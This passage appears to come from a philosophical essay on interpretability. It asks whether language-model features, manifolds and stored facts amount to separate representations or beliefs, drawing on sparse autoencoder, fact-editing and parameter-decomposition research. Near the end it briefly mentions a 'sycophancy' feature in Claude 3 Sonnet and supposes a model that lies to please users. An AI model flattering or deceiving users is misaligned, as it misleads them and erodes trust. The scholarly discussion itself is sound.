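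To find candidates, the researchers grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. A sparse autoencoder could describe a circle with two entries, but both would usually have to be active. The sparsity rule favours many entries around the circle with only a few active at once, so neighbouring entries point in similar directions. The researchers rebuilt the activation vectors from each group's entries alone and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in a larger model, Mistral 7B.

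### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", using 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation vector at that text token with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about that day.

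The effect is the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer that the new day would require, so a negative number means that the new answer won. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted to these prompts gave −2.58, and the plane found by the sparse autoencoder gave −2.01. With the same two planes in layer 6, the fitted one left the answers about level, at 0.03, while the autoencoder's gave −2.32. The autoencoder's plane therefore worked over more of the network, although nobody had fitted it to the task.

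The researchers also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, where no day lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day. These experiments are good evidence that the circle has a causal role of its own. They are weaker evidence that it can be altered separately, because averaging away everything else removed the features that should have stayed the same.

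### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence on that point. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although the tokens it receives don't come with their lengths.

The model represents the count along a twisting curve, often called a *manifold*. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between these averages. A single direction can still predict 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count.

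One reason for the curve is that it can keep 150 counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length, whereas along a straight line the largest count would need a far longer vector than the smallest. The other reason is that the model computes by rotating the curve, which it couldn't do if the counts lay along a single straight line. Some of its attention heads, the parts that compare different positions in a text, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the text's line width. They do this with a small offset, so the dot product is largest when the line of text is nearly full.

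The researchers then changed the count in a prompt by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six-dimensional part of the vector. Removing that part damaged the prediction of line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. So, judging by the model's predictions, the count can change without disturbing much else.

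Near its end, the network represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along two curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A later layer can compare them with a simple cut-off to determine whether the word fits. The two quantities have separate vehicles, even though each takes many values.

### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through ten dictionary entries. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activated both. Two or three entries were active at a time, and together the ten could reconstruct all 150 positions quite well. The researchers describe the entries and the curve as two views of the same object, but think an explanation that stops at the entries imposes a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple thing into many pieces.

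The number of pieces can depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 entries on an artificial circle, and each larger dictionary divided it more finely. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because a single common curve took up most of the entries. However, when the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real networks.

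Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They found what they call *dilution*, in which many entries with overlapping ranges cover a curve, more than the curve has dimensions. This lies between the ideal, where a small fixed group of entries covers all the curve's dimensions and is active everywhere on it, and the other extreme, where each entry covers its own stretch. On the curve for years, some entries carried information about the decade, while others were active for years ending in a particular digit.

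This may help explain why steering with single entries often works badly. Moving Llama's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed its answers smoothly, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that adding one entry's direction pushes the state off the curve. In the seven-day example, adding 2 units of Wednesday's direction to Monday gives (0.55, 1.95), which is between Tuesday and Wednesday in angle but twice as far from the centre as any day.

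### How common are they?

Bhalla and colleagues call curved features "ubiquitous", but their first examples came from concepts they expected to vary smoothly, such as temperature, age and colour, in sentences they wrote so that little else changed. These examples show that curves are easy to find for such concepts, but not that most features are curved. They later developed a search that groups entries that are active together, and it found a curve they hadn't looked for, which corresponds to the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

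Engels and colleagues found few clear cases of multi-dimensional features. Of 1,000 groups of entries in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their combined measure of irreducibility. Many other groups also scored well but had no shape they could interpret. The researchers didn't know whether their method had missed other such features, they had failed to recognise some, or there were "truly not that many". Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to suspect the method, since entries for different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions.

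Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, used a dictionary in which one entry can cover several dimensions. In the model Qwen 3.5, most entries needed very few dimensions, and a long tail needed more. They conclude that multi-dimensional features are common, but acknowledge that much of the structure is one-dimensional. An earlier paper on the method, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), displays shapes that its authors spent about an hour choosing. For comparison, it also shows the first four entries, one of which combined words like "global" with words like "believe". So an entry that covers several dimensions doesn't necessarily stand for one thing.

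Models can also differ in how many dimensions they use for the same content. According to *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), two Gemma models use three or four dimensions for a row's position in a table, while the middle layers of Qwen3-4B use one. So far, the clear cases of content that needs more than one direction are mostly times, quantities and other things with a natural order. There is much less evidence that a property like "this text is a recipe" does.

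Some researchers doubt that the curves are features. Vompa accepts that they exist but treats each point on a curve as a combination of sparse features. Such a description is always possible, because any point on a circle is a sum of its two nearest entries. Data in which features occur together can also produce circular layouts on its own. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention heads rotate the curve as a whole, which is a reason to treat it as one item in that model.

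### A dial or seven labels?

If the circle is one item, its vehicle is the activity in a plane, and the day is the value that this vehicle currently has. A dial works like this, with one pointer that can point to any of seven labels. Alternatively, we could treat each point on the circle as a token of its own. The two options do very differently on the five tests:

| Test | The whole circle is one token | Each day is a separate token |
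|---|---|---|
| Spatial distinctness | Fails | Fails |
| Separate readability | Passes with two dot products, apart from interference | Fails if the strength varies or two days are present |
| Unique decomposition | Passes, given the plane | Fails if two days are present |
| Separate alterability | Passes approximately | Fails |
| Selective causal role | Passes | Fails |

Adding Monday and Wednesday shows the problem with the second option. Their sum is (0.78, 0.97), which is the same as Tuesday at a strength of 1.25. Because this state could be either the two days together or Tuesday alone, Monday can't have an effect while Wednesday is present and idle. Raising Monday also changes the reading for Tuesday by 0.62 times as much. The days behave like alternative positions of one pointer, which can be in only one position at a time.

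The first option also works better when dictionaries divide the same plane differently. In experiments by Dooms and colleagues, individual entries of different dictionaries agreed only 15 to 50 per cent, but the subspaces they covered together agreed more than 90 per cent when the sparsity settings were similar.

O'Brien and Opie's definition is plausible only if it requires separate objects for items of data that can be present together, such as the day and the language of the text. Requiring them for all distinct items, including alternatives such as Monday and Tuesday, would be too strict. A computer's memory cell uses the same parts for 0 and 1, and a square on a Turing machine's tape can hold any symbol, but nobody concludes that these machines lack explicit representations.

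### Separate vehicles and separate values

A third option is to deny that a dial is a token of the classical kind. A symbol on a tape comes from a fixed alphabet, and small differences in the ink don't change which symbol it is. But when Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the character count, the typical error was about five characters, so the state for 42 is hard to tell from the state for 43. Days are closer to an alphabet because they cluster at seven points, although Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's representation of "very late on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Tuesday.

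This option gives the circle the same results as the first on all five tests, but it also requires the values to be discrete. Having discrete values is different from having discrete vehicles. A thermometer and a barometer on the same wall are separate vehicles with continuous values. A screen that shows only the total of two dice has discrete values, from 2 to 12, but no separate vehicle for either die.

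Requiring discrete values would also exclude much more than circles and curves. As Gurnee and colleagues note, even an ordinary feature has a magnitude, so activity along the French direction can be 2, 2.1 or anything in between. Anyone who rejects the circle because its values are graded should reject the French feature too. There may be good reasons to want discrete values, since a machine that follows exact rules has to identify exactly which symbol it has. But Ramsey and colleagues asked whether one item could change or act without another, and items with graded values can do that as well as items with discrete ones.

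It can still be hard to tell how many vehicles there are. The entries for years might each cover part of a single curve, or the decade and the final digit might have separate vehicles. Researchers would have good evidence for two vehicles if they could change 1987 to 1997 by editing only the decade, and to 1988 by editing only the digit.

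## Would separate features give a network separate beliefs?

Ramsey and colleagues could accept that every feature in an activation vector is an explicit token and still deny that the network has any beliefs. The content of a belief is a whole proposition, such as that the dog bit the man, so a feature for dogs is not a belief about dogs. Beliefs also outlast any pattern of activity. And believing a proposition means taking it to be true, not just having it in mind.

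### Who bit whom?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes towards propositions, such as belief and desire. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts won't show which.

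Word order causes the same problem here as it did with Jack and Jill. A network with one feature each for dogs, men and biting would have the same active features for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". It could instead have a separate feature for every proposition, but 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs already make 100 million propositions of this form. If it had features for words in roles, it would need only 2,100, with 1,000 for who acts, 1,000 for who is acted on and 100 for verbs.

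Role features only work for one event at a time. If the dog bit the man and the cat scratched the boy, the active features are the same as if the dog bit the boy and the cat scratched the man. The dictionary of coloured shapes had the same problem with a blue square and a red circle. The network also needs some way to bind together the participants in each event.

Language models seem to link entities to their attributes partly with tags. Millière and Buckner report that on some tasks, a model adds the same extra vector, a *binding ID*, to its vectors for an entity and for that entity's attribute. In "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France", Greg and Italy get one tag and Anna and France get another, so later layers can match each person with the right country. Chalmers describes how Feng and others used such tags in 2024 to read propositions from a model. One classifier finds names,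 another finds countries, and a third checks which of them match.

On this account, a pair of vectors with matching tags represents the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, and the proposition has no direction of its own. The pair still seems enough to count as a separate token, since a proposition in a semantic network is also just a node linked to other nodes, and changing one tag should break up the proposition without removing the representation of Greg or Italy.

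Other studies describe a messier arrangement. Earlier work found a binding mechanism that depends on where items come in the text, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) uses a mixture of three mechanisms to predict models' answers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to change "spy" to "astronaut" in the activations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers edit the vector for every text token from "spy" to the end of the sentence because they hypothesize that each of these vectors contains its own encoding of the spy. If they are right, editing only one vector would leave the other encodings unchanged.

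It is also unclear how well models represent who did what to whom, as opposed to which noun is the subject. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the representations of sentences in four models. The overall similarity between two sentences' representations depended on syntax and not on whether the same participants had the same roles, whereas people's similarity judgments did reflect the roles. This alone is weak evidence that the models don't represent roles, because roles could be a small but readable part of a large vector. But they also found little evidence of roles in any subset of the hidden units. The information could still be elsewhere, for instance in the attention heads.

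Zhang and McCoy seem to disagree, since their classifiers could read the subject and object of a sentence from a single activation vector with high accuracy. But all their sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", where the subject is always the one who acts. Their result fits a model that tracks syntax, as Denning and colleagues found. When Zhang and McCoy tested the effects of edits, they had the model complete prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The right answer is "linguist", but a model could get it by naming whichever person the second sentence hasn't mentioned.

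Some features do have propositions as contents, such as "this text is in French." A cleaner example is a network that Kenneth Li and others trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that classifiers could identify from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When Li's team edited the activations to change a square, the network's moves fit the altered board. "There is a black tile on e4" is a proposition, and in this network it has a vehicle that researchers can change. However, an Othello board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, so the network can have a vehicle for every proposition it needs. Nobody could list everything a language model might have to represent.

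### Patterns pass and beliefs last

Some early critics of Ramsey and colleagues proposed that beliefs are patterns of activation. When Network A receives the proposition that dogs have fur, its four hidden units have the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own set of four values, so perhaps that set is the belief.

Ramsey and colleagues replied first that patterns don't last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it today. The network has its pattern for dogs and fur only while it processes that input. Their second reply was that people have a huge number of beliefs at once, while a network has at most one pattern at a time.

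Features in superposition show that one pattern can carry several contents at once, contrary to the assumption behind the reply about numbers. By Chalmers's account, about a hundred entries in the 34-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were active at a time. A language model also computes a vector for each text token at each layer and can use the earlier vectors when processing later text tokens, so by the end of a long conversation it has thousands of vectors available.

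But this doesn't explain how a model could have beliefs about kangaroos while it is working on something else. When it is writing a recipe for bread, there is no reason for any feature about marsupials to be active, yet it would answer a question about them correctly. Superposition lets a network represent more things at once, but it doesn't make those representations last.

Information in a prompt is an intermediate case. If a user writes that the car keys are in the refrigerator, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation. Ramsey and colleagues mention critics who complained that networks like theirs need massive retraining to learn one proposition, while a person only needs to be told. A language model can also learn a proposition by being told, but it keeps the information only while the text remains in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein use this point against an argument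 of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that believers must be able to change their beliefs in response to strong evidence. They reply that although a model's weights are fixed after training, its activations respond to evidence in the prompt.

Philosophers often distinguish *occurrent* beliefs, which are active at the moment, from *dispositional* ones, which a person has even when asleep. Chalmers, like Goldstein and Levinstein, puts the occurrent kind in a network's activations and the dispositional kind in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues considered the idea that a network can have a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water around. They agreed that such dispositions last but argued that they aren't separate, because the state of the weights that produces one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the state that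 produces another. They concluded that it makes no sense to say that Clouseau's disposition about the train was active and his disposition about the hotel was idle.

This is their strongest reply to the idea that features could be beliefs, and we can't rebut it with evidence about activations. When researchers made a model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", they changed its activations but not its stored facts.

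### Splitting the weights into parts

The two-weight network with its facts about dogs and cats showed that stored facts can share every weight and still be separate. In a slightly larger example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs stores the locations of two landmarks, and its weights can be split into one set for each fact. The Eiffel Tower has the input direction (0.6, 0.8), and Paris has the output direction (0.8, 0.6). The Brandenburg Gate has the input direction (0.8, −0.6), and Berlin has the output direction (0.6, −0.8). The weights for one fact are the products of each number in its output direction and each number in its input direction. Each of the layer's actual weights is the sum of the corresponding weights for the two facts.

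| Weight | Eiffel Tower fact | Brandenburg Gate fact | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Second input to first output | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| First input to second output | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Second input to second output | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

All four weights store both facts, but the two facts' input directions are at right angles, so the answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower depends only on what the Eiffel Tower fact adds to the weights. The layer has two dispositions, and we can tell which one produced an answer.

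The four weights alone don't determine this split. We could also split them by input, with the first input's two weights in one part and the second input's two in the other, and these parts would add up to the same layer. But then every question about a landmark would use both parts. The split into facts uses only one part per question, so it is the simpler account of what the layer does with its inputs.

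Researchers use this idea to split trained networks into components, a method called *parameter decomposition*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for components that add up to the original weights, using as few as possible on any one input. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), each component reads one direction and writes another, as in the table. Each also has an importance value for every text token, which is zero when the component isn't used. A component with a value of zero is a stored item that was idle for that token. Ramsey and colleagues thought we couldn't identify such items in a distributed network.

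*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a similar method to language models. It notes that a network's parameters don't come in discrete sets, so researchers need some way to divide them. The method splits each table of weights into more pieces than the table has independent directions, then groups pieces that work together. The choice of pieces depends on their effects later in the network as well as on the weights in a single layer.

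These methods make clear how the inseparability claim could be false, but they don't show that the parts are beliefs. A component that reads one direction and writes another might store where the Eiffel Tower is, but it could just as well store half of that fact, or a rule for putting a comma after "however". When a layer has more components than inputs, the stored items also interfere with one another, as features do.

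### Rewriting one fact

In the example of Henry, a man wakes from a nap having lost one belief and nothing else. In the closest experiment on a language model, Kevin Meng and others (2022) tried to change one stored fact at a time. Budding (2025) gives a philosophical account of this experiment in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

The researchers first looked for where the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They ran the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the activations so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to certain middle layers, which Meng's team thought worked like a lookup table, with the subject as the key and facts about it as the value. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the key for the Eiffel Tower led to Rome.

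The edited model also gave the new location when the prompt was paraphrased, and Chalmers mentions that it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. In another example, from Budding, an edit changed the tower's location to Berlin, and the model then described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach it. Most unrelated facts stayed the same, but the scores for generalising to paraphrases and for leaving other facts alone were high but not perfect.

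The small layer in the table suggests why both kinds of failure occur. To move the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, we replace Paris with Berlin in the tower's part of the weights. This also changes the output for any other input whose direction overlaps with the tower's, in proportion to the overlap. If "the iron tower by the Seine" has an overlap of 0.9, its output moves 90 per cent of the way from Paris to Berlin, as it should. If the Louvre has an overlap of 0.3, its output moves 30 per cent of the way, although it shouldn't move at all. Budding also suspects superposition, but some edits may instead have missed the right target.

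Chalmers regards these edits as fragile. After an edit relocated the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It also seemed to treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that the edits affect words more than concepts.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to call the stored item a belief, but if anything it suggests that stored items are too separate, not that they are inseparable. We would ordinarily count "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome has the Eiffel Tower" as nearly the same belief, yet the model seems to store them as two associations. The same thing happens without editing in the "reversal curse", which Goldstein and Levinstein mention, where models that have learned that A is B fail to conclude that B is A. Damage to unrelated facts is better evidence for Ramsey and colleagues' view, because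 it shows that some stored items can't change independently.

The edits also may not have changed the stored fact itself. Budding describes a 2023 study by Peter Hase and others that found edits worked about equally well in layers other than the ones where the fact seemed to be. So an edit may succeed by adding a new association that overrides the old one. That would show that a network can gain a stored item without losing others, but common sense also assumes that beliefs can be lost one at a time. To test that in a network, someone would have to delete a fact, as Henry's nap did, and check that the model had lost nothing else.

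### Having a content in mind without believing it

A model asked to continue a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will write about tourists who see the tower on their way to the Colosseum. It must be representing the tower as being in Rome, but we wouldn't say it believes this, because it would still give a traveller directions to Paris. The features for the tower, for Rome and for the link between them could all be explicit tokens whether the model believed the tower was in Rome or only represented it that way for the story.

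Chalmers's main example is about safety, where it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that an earthquake has happened or has an earthquake as a goal. These are different attitudes to the same proposition. A system can also suppose a proposition for the sake of argument, or give it a probability of 0.25.

Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for *thought logging*, in which a program would list a system's propositional attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A sparse autoencoder could log active features, but someone would still have to work out which concepts belong together in a proposition and what attitude the system has to it. Some features aren't concepts. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had a "sycophancy" feature that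 was active when the model was being sycophantic, and a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. Chalmers allows that attitudes might have features of their own, such as one for uncertainty, but found no clear case in the published work.

A model might simply tag some contents as true and use the tags when generating text. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this idea in a footnote and report that researchers disagree about the evidence. Several teams have trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Millière and Buckner report that such classifiers did worse than chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negations of the same statements. A classifier that had only learned to detect that "Paris" and "France" go together would fail in this way, because it would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

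Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. It should mostly track the truth, it should be logically consistent with the others, the same method should be able to read it whatever the subject, and the model should use it to guide what it writes. They conclude that current methods don't meet this standard. None of these conditions requires a tag, and the Othello network shows why a system might not need one. Its representation of the board guides every move, and it never represents a board just for a story, so it treats everything it represents as true. A language model does need to distinguish fact from fiction, but the difference might lie in how later layers use a content, in which case a list of active features wouldn't include it.

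### What is left of the eliminativist argument?

Language models seem to have states we can interpret once we look at directions instead of neurons, and Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code would be a serious problem for them. Strictly speaking, superposition puts language models outside the argument's scope without refuting the argument, because its conclusion was conditional. Ramsey and colleagues pointed out that they "win by default" if memory doesn't work like Network A. But the argument is much less interesting if large trained networks aren't like Network A.

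A more cautious conclusion is that the argument fails for what a network is representing now but survives for what it has stored. The distinction matters because most of what people ordinarily call beliefs are stored, like the one about kangaroos. This conclusion also seems closest to the evidence. Parameter decomposition and fact editing have made it hard to maintain that stored items in a distributed network can't be separate, but the separate parts researchers have found are associations, which may be smaller than beliefs and don't always change cleanly.

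Budding suggests calling what is stored *tacit knowledge*, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Davies argued in 1990 that a system has tacit knowledge of a fact if one internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", is responsible for all the answers that depend on that fact. A system that had memorised each answer separately wouldn't qualify, even if it gave the same answers. Changing the common factor should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower and no others, and Budding thinks the experiments by Meng's team provide preliminary evidence of this. This sense of "tacit" is stricter than Lewis Smith's, in which tacit knowledge could be a collection of unrelated rules of thumb.

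Davies himself denied that distributed networks could have tacit knowledge. He required all the inputs that engage a common factor to share some physical property, but in such networks the pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the requirement so that similar inputs need only have similar vectors. If features are real, this may be unnecessary, because two vectors can differ in many ways and still have the same component along a coffee direction. That component would be the shared property Davies required.

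This kind of tacit knowledge has much of what Ramsey and colleagues asked for, including separate effects, but Budding doesn't claim that it amounts to belief. People can use a belief for almost any purpose, while tacit knowledge may work only in certain tasks, and someone may have it without the concepts needed to state it. Budding also notes that one could call such knowledge tacit only because finding it takes special tools, in which case it might be explicit in every other sense.

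Both conclusions assume that separate beliefs need separate tokens. *Interpretationists*, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, deny this. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, and whether it has internal states of a certain kind isn't directly relevant. On this view, Network A could be part of a believer, and so could a language model with no separable features. Chalmers, who isn't an interpretationist, similarly thinks that a network can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. He is willing to use a notion of attitude so broad that even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

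Language models don't easily count as having beliefs under interpretationism. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious obstacle is that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute stable goals. One could reply that each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs, or that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes lies to achieve it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but expect it to be easier for representationalists to answer, who require internal states with the right content and role, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

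Ramsey and colleagues have an example that is awkward for interpretationists. Alice went to her office wanting both to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, who she believed would be there. Common sense allows that only the second desire made her go, even though she would have gone to send the email if the assistant had been away. Whichever desire made her go, she behaved the same way and would have done the same things in other circumstances, so any fact about why she went must be about what happened inside her. An interpretationist can deny that there is any such fact, but only by giving up part of the common-sense picture to keep beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to keep that part needs states that can be present without causing the action, and so has a reason to care whether a network's features and stored facts are separate.
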